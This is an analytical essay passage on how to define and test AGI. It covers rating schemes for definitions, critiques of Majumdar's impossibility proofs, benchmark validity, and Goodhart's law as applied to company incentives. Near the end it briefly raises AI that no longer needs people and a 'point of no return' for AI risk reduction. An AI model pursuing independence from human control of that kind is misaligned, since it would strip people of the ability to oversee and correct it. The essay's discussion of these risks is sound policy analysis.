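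A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The procedure gives no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

These are the paper's ratings of some familiar definitions.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
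|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, tested by ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

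Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim holds under the first definition if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under OpenAI's charter, it can't be settled without evidence that AI could replace workers in most jobs. It fails under the other three definitions, because Levels of AGI rated the models only "Emerging", the models had serious gaps in memory, and the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. He concludes that people who make the claim take the phrase "well-educated adult" from a strict definition but apply it leniently.

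The 24% figure is out of date, since newer models do far better on ARC-AGI-2. So once people have fixed a definition of AGI, new evidence can change whether a system meets it, even if that evidence can't settle which definition to choose.

Under these rules, "better than a skilled programmer" would probably get "partial" for testability and comparator, because it names a profession but doesn't specify which programmer or which tasks. It would get "low" for breadth, autonomy and stability. If it specified everything the shop's manager would need before handing over her code, every rating except breadth could rise.

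The procedure has had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that other people might rate them differently. He designed the procedure for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger would accept more false alarms and might prefer a definition that scores worse under this procedure.

### What mathematics can rule out

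In *The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper, Angshul Majumdar tries to prove that AGI has no absolute boundary. The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent must satisfy nine conditions, or axioms, such as succeeding at most tasks, adapting to a new task after limited practice, and accurately estimating its own chance of success.

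His central result is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Suppose the agent has to complete 75% of the shop's backlog of 200 programming jobs. It completes 160, or 80%, so it passes. If 20 of the hour-long jobs had been two-week jobs instead, the same agent would have completed 145, or 72.5%, and failed.

The result is correct and is a good reason to specify the tasks. Majumdar goes further and calls it a category error to give a date for AGI without specifying them. But several forecasting questions about AGI list tasks and pass marks, so his objection applies only to predictions that don't specify tasks.

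He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI, but his proof doesn't show this. Let δ be the share of tasks on which the definition tolerates failure, and p the smaller share on which the agent fails now. If someone replaces a random share η of the tasks with ones the agent always fails, its failure rate becomes

(1 − η)p + η

This exceeds δ only if η is greater than (δ − p) / (1 − p). If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 4%, more than 6% of the tasks have to change before the agent no longer meets the definition. A tiny change is enough only when the agent's failure rate is already very close to the limit.

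Majumdar's other main result is that no computer program can certify AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which applies to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. No single method can always decide correctly, from a program's code, whether the program has such a property. Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that AGI depends only on an agent's behavior, and that a certifier must always give an answer and never be wrong about any agent.

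A practical test doesn't have to work for every possible program. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that just prints "hello" will. Majumdar's own definition also limits an agent's resources. If the list of tasks is finite and each attempt must end when the budget runs out, testers can run the agent on every task and count its successes, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the test. If the list is too long, they can estimate the success rate from a random sample, though this isn't a mathematical proof. An agent that completes 180 of 200 randomly chosen tasks probably has a true success rate between about 85% and 93%.

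Majumdar concludes that an AI can't improve itself by a method that requires it to certify its successor as AGI. The claim from consequences doesn't depend on such a method. A company can adopt a new coding agent simply because it gets more research done than the old one.

### Whether a test measures the intended ability

A more practical problem is what psychologists call construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can give consistent results and still lack it, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every time and be useless for measuring fitness. Aguilera Briones notes that examiners could agree on a system's score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues even if the score doesn't mean what it would for a person.

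Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing its results with other evidence. Scores on a good programming test should correlate with scores on other programming tests and predict how well an agent works on a real project. SWE-bench Verified was a poor predictor in METR's study, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. A test of general intelligence should also give low scores to systems with only narrow skills.

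For coding agents, this raises the questions of whether a test measures programming skill and whether programming skill indicates general ability. OpenAI's audits of flawed benchmarks help to answer the first question. Answering the second requires testing the same agents on other kinds of work, which even a perfect programming test wouldn't do.

A benchmark can also become less valid over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It also cites evidence that questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data.

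### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy, where a statistical pattern tends to stop holding once a government relies on it for control.

AI benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability even if nobody cheats. Suppose half of the variation in models' scores comes from real ability and half from quirks that help only on that test. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and normally distributed. If a company tries many versions of a model and releases one that scores 10 points above average, only 5 of those points reflect better ability, on average. If the company also trains its models on similar questions, so that quirks cause three-quarters of the variation, only 2.5 of the 10 points reflect better ability.

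AI companies have an especially strong incentive to claim they have built AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that these companies have promised AGI within a few years. Declaring it could help a company attract customers and staff, and failing to deliver it could hurt its valuation. They argue that a definition based on benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks without necessarily being useful.

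Goodhart's law matters less when a test closely resembles the real job. A company that trained an agent to clear backlogs like the shop's would give the manager what she wanted. Testers can also keep changing the questions. The RAND report suggests releasing new questions every month, generating them during the test, or keeping them secret under strict access controls.

Changing the questions makes it harder to keep a threshold stable, though. If a company has to reach 80% on a test that changes every month, someone has to make sure that 80% is equally hard to reach each time. A fixed test avoids this problem but gives companies time to practice. Comparing the AI with people on each new set helps, because the human scores show whether the questions have become harder.

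### The case for dropping AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect that people could doubt whether AGI had been achieved, and that its effects wouldn't be immediate.

Definitions of AGI can be divided into three kinds. Some depend on AI's effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. Laboratory tests can't measure those effects, because the effects depend on what people allow AI to do. However capable an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Other definitions require a humanlike mind, which is hard to observe. The most common definitions use behavior on tests, but companies can design their systems to score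 well on those tests.

The label "AGI" might tell us little. In one thought experiment, a much better version of OpenAI's o3 can find any web page and download any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program. It might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs. This is also a problem for the idea that a good enough coding agent is a general worker.

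Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even an undisputed AGI would change the economy slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because businesses had to reorganize and workers had to learn new skills. If AGI also spread slowly, people could judge only in retrospect whether a particular system had been transformative. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes the essay as a follow-up to their broader argument that AI is a "normal technology", by which they don't mean mundane or predictable.

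This argument is strong for hospitals and schools but weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new coding agent the day they finish it. METR's study suggests that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might greatly accelerate its own development, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, because AGI could arrive long before or after the acceleration.

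They also wrote that a declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event". This wasn't quite true while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an AGI clause, but it is more accurate now. OpenAI's decision to pause some training in August 2026 also supports the claim, since the company acted on specific safety concerns without first deciding whether its models were AGI.

### Keeping the term as a loose direction

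Some people would keep the term without expecting it to mark a particular point. Jasmine Sun collected more than 20 definitions of AGI for jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, she concluded that AGI is better seen as an aspiration for the AI community than as a technical milestone. Todd thinks the point of a definition is to pick out an important concept, and says people can call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want.

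People can use the term AGI without defining it exactly, as they do with love and justice. Toner agrees, but she thinks AGI is now too close for the term to serve as a general direction. Twenty years ago, people used it for something far more general than a spam filter. Now one person may use it for o3 with tools, another for an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a brain. To describe something further off, she prefers "superintelligence" or simply "AI that's far more capable than what we have today".

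A loose term works in a book title or a company's mission statement, but it causes trouble when people make a consequence depend on whether the term applies, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

### Replacing it with several milestones

Toner recommends naming the specific change one expects and explaining why it matters. She gives four examples:

- AI that fully automates AI research could set off very rapid progress.
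- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips could do without them.
- AI that is conscious would change how people ought to treat it.

Cotra's milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy could divide the first of Toner's milestones into stages. Toner's milestones may also arrive in any order, so a single date for AGI would hide the differences between them.

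Replacing "AGI" with another term doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as people" doesn't specify which people or what they have to adapt to. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a "point of no return" after which people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them. That date may matter most for safety, but the post notes that people might lose this ability gradually.

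The RAND report suggests more concrete triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. One is that AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own. The Claude agents that translated Bun into Rust completed a much larger project, but Sumner supervised them throughout. Someone would have to decide how much supervision "on their own" allows.

Another trigger is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the shorter research tasks in its data without help, but fewer of the longer ones. How close this is to 50% of all AI research depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or the value of the results, and on whether choosing research questions counts as a task.

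These problems resemble the ones with AGI but are smaller. Two people who disagree about whether the Bun agents worked on their own can count how often Sumner had to step in, but they may not agree on what to count to decide whether Claude is AGI.
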